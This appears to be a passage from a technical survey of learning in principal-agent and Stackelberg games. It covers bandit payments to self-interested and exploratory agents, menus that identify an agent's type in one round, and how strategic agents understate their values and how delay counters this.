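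A single choice is now weaker evidence, because the patient may refuse a payment that he would accept if he knew the drug better, or accept it once out of curiosity. A binary search that treats each answer as final could settle on the wrong payment. Dogan and colleagues instead use a linear programme to find the rewards that best explain all of his choices together. They require the probability that he chooses the wrong action to stay below a certain bound, and show that a simple agent who usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes explores meets this condition. The principal's regret is then sublinear, but it includes losses from his mistakes and experiments as well as from her own.

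*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) studies two kinds of learner. A self-interested agent always takes the action whose past average reward plus payment is highest, so the payment needed for an action changes as he gains experience. If the patient's first week on the drug went badly, the clinic must pay him more, but may be able to pay less after a few better weeks. An exploratory agent sometimes takes another action, with probability at most c√(log(2t)/t) in round t, for a constant c that the principal knows. For c = 1, this allows at most about 7,600 exploratory rounds in a million on average, so she can still learn by repeating each test.

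In these papers the principal announces her payments before the agent chooses, but in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* she makes no commitment, and the agent has to predict her behaviour from the past. She can sometimes exploit an agent who relies on long-run averages, because he reacts late when she changes her strategy. The stricter kind of learning mentioned earlier, which rules out gains from consistently swapping one action for another, protects him only if he has no private information. Earlier work on auctions and Stackelberg games with hidden types shows that she can sometimes earn much more than the best-response value even from an agent who learns this way.

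### Menus for a fixed type

A principal who faces the same agent in every round can also offer him several policies at once and see which he picks. *Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions* (Han, Albert and Xu, 2023) shows that such a menu can reveal the agent's fixed type in a single round.

A seller can learn a buyer's exact value for an item in one round by letting him choose any probability x of receiving it, at a price of x²/2. A buyer with value v maximises vx − x²/2, so he chooses x = v. With ordinary prices, finding his value among 1,000 possibilities by binary search would take 10 rounds.

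In a Stackelberg game, the principal picks a commitment that lies well inside a best-response region for every type, and offers all commitments within a small distance of it. No type's response changes within this menu, so each type picks the point that lies furthest in the direction he prefers. Types that prefer different directions pick different points. If she knows the list of possible types, one choice therefore identifies the agent, however long the list is. (Because her probabilities add up to 1, the directions must still differ after subtracting each type's average payoff.)

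Menus save no time when the principal can vary her policy in only one direction. If she has two actions, every type of agent picks one of the menu's two ends, so his pick splits the types into at most two groups. In Han and colleagues' setting, the principal then needs about log₂K rounds to identify which of K types the agent has. Under a mild extra condition, single commitments do equally well. Security games have the same limitation. If all commitments in a menu lead the attacker to the same target, every type picks the one that protects that target least.

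With a menu, the principal can also solve the hard game of Peng and colleagues in one round. For example, if she has 20 actions, she can offer all 184,756 ways of splitting probability evenly over 10 of them. An agent with a secret action then picks the split that makes that action worth taking. Without a menu, she could need up to 184,756 rounds to find that split.

If the principal has no list of types, Han and colleagues' method needs about n²L rounds for an agent with n actions. They compare this with Peng and colleagues' figure of n³L, which is for security games. But Han and colleagues assume that the principal already knows, for each of the agent's actions, a commitment that leads him to take it. Finding such commitments is the step that takes exponentially long in the hard game.

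The method also assumes that the agent picks what is best for him in the current round. An agent with a fixed type has good reason not to, because the principal will use his answer in every later round. Suppose that after the first round, a seller charges a buyer just under the value he revealed. If the buyer understates his value by d, he loses d²/2 in the first round and saves d in each later one. With a discount factor of 0.9, those savings are worth 9d, so every understatement benefits him. A small enough understatement benefits even a buyer who puts very little weight on the future.

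In the hard game, the agent has even less reason to be honest. He gains less than one part in 60 million by choosing the right split, so almost any later benefit is enough to make him choose a different one.

Delay helps if types are clearly different and the agent discounts the future. If the buyer's value is a multiple of 0.1, the smallest useful lie costs him 0.005. If his discount factor is 0.9, the seller can make every lie unprofitable by waiting 50 rounds before she uses his answer. A 50-round wait is still fast, but binary search over these values would take only about four answers, so the wait removes much of the menu's advantage. If he does not discount the future, she has to make honesty his best choice over the whole game, as the ranger does with the poacher.
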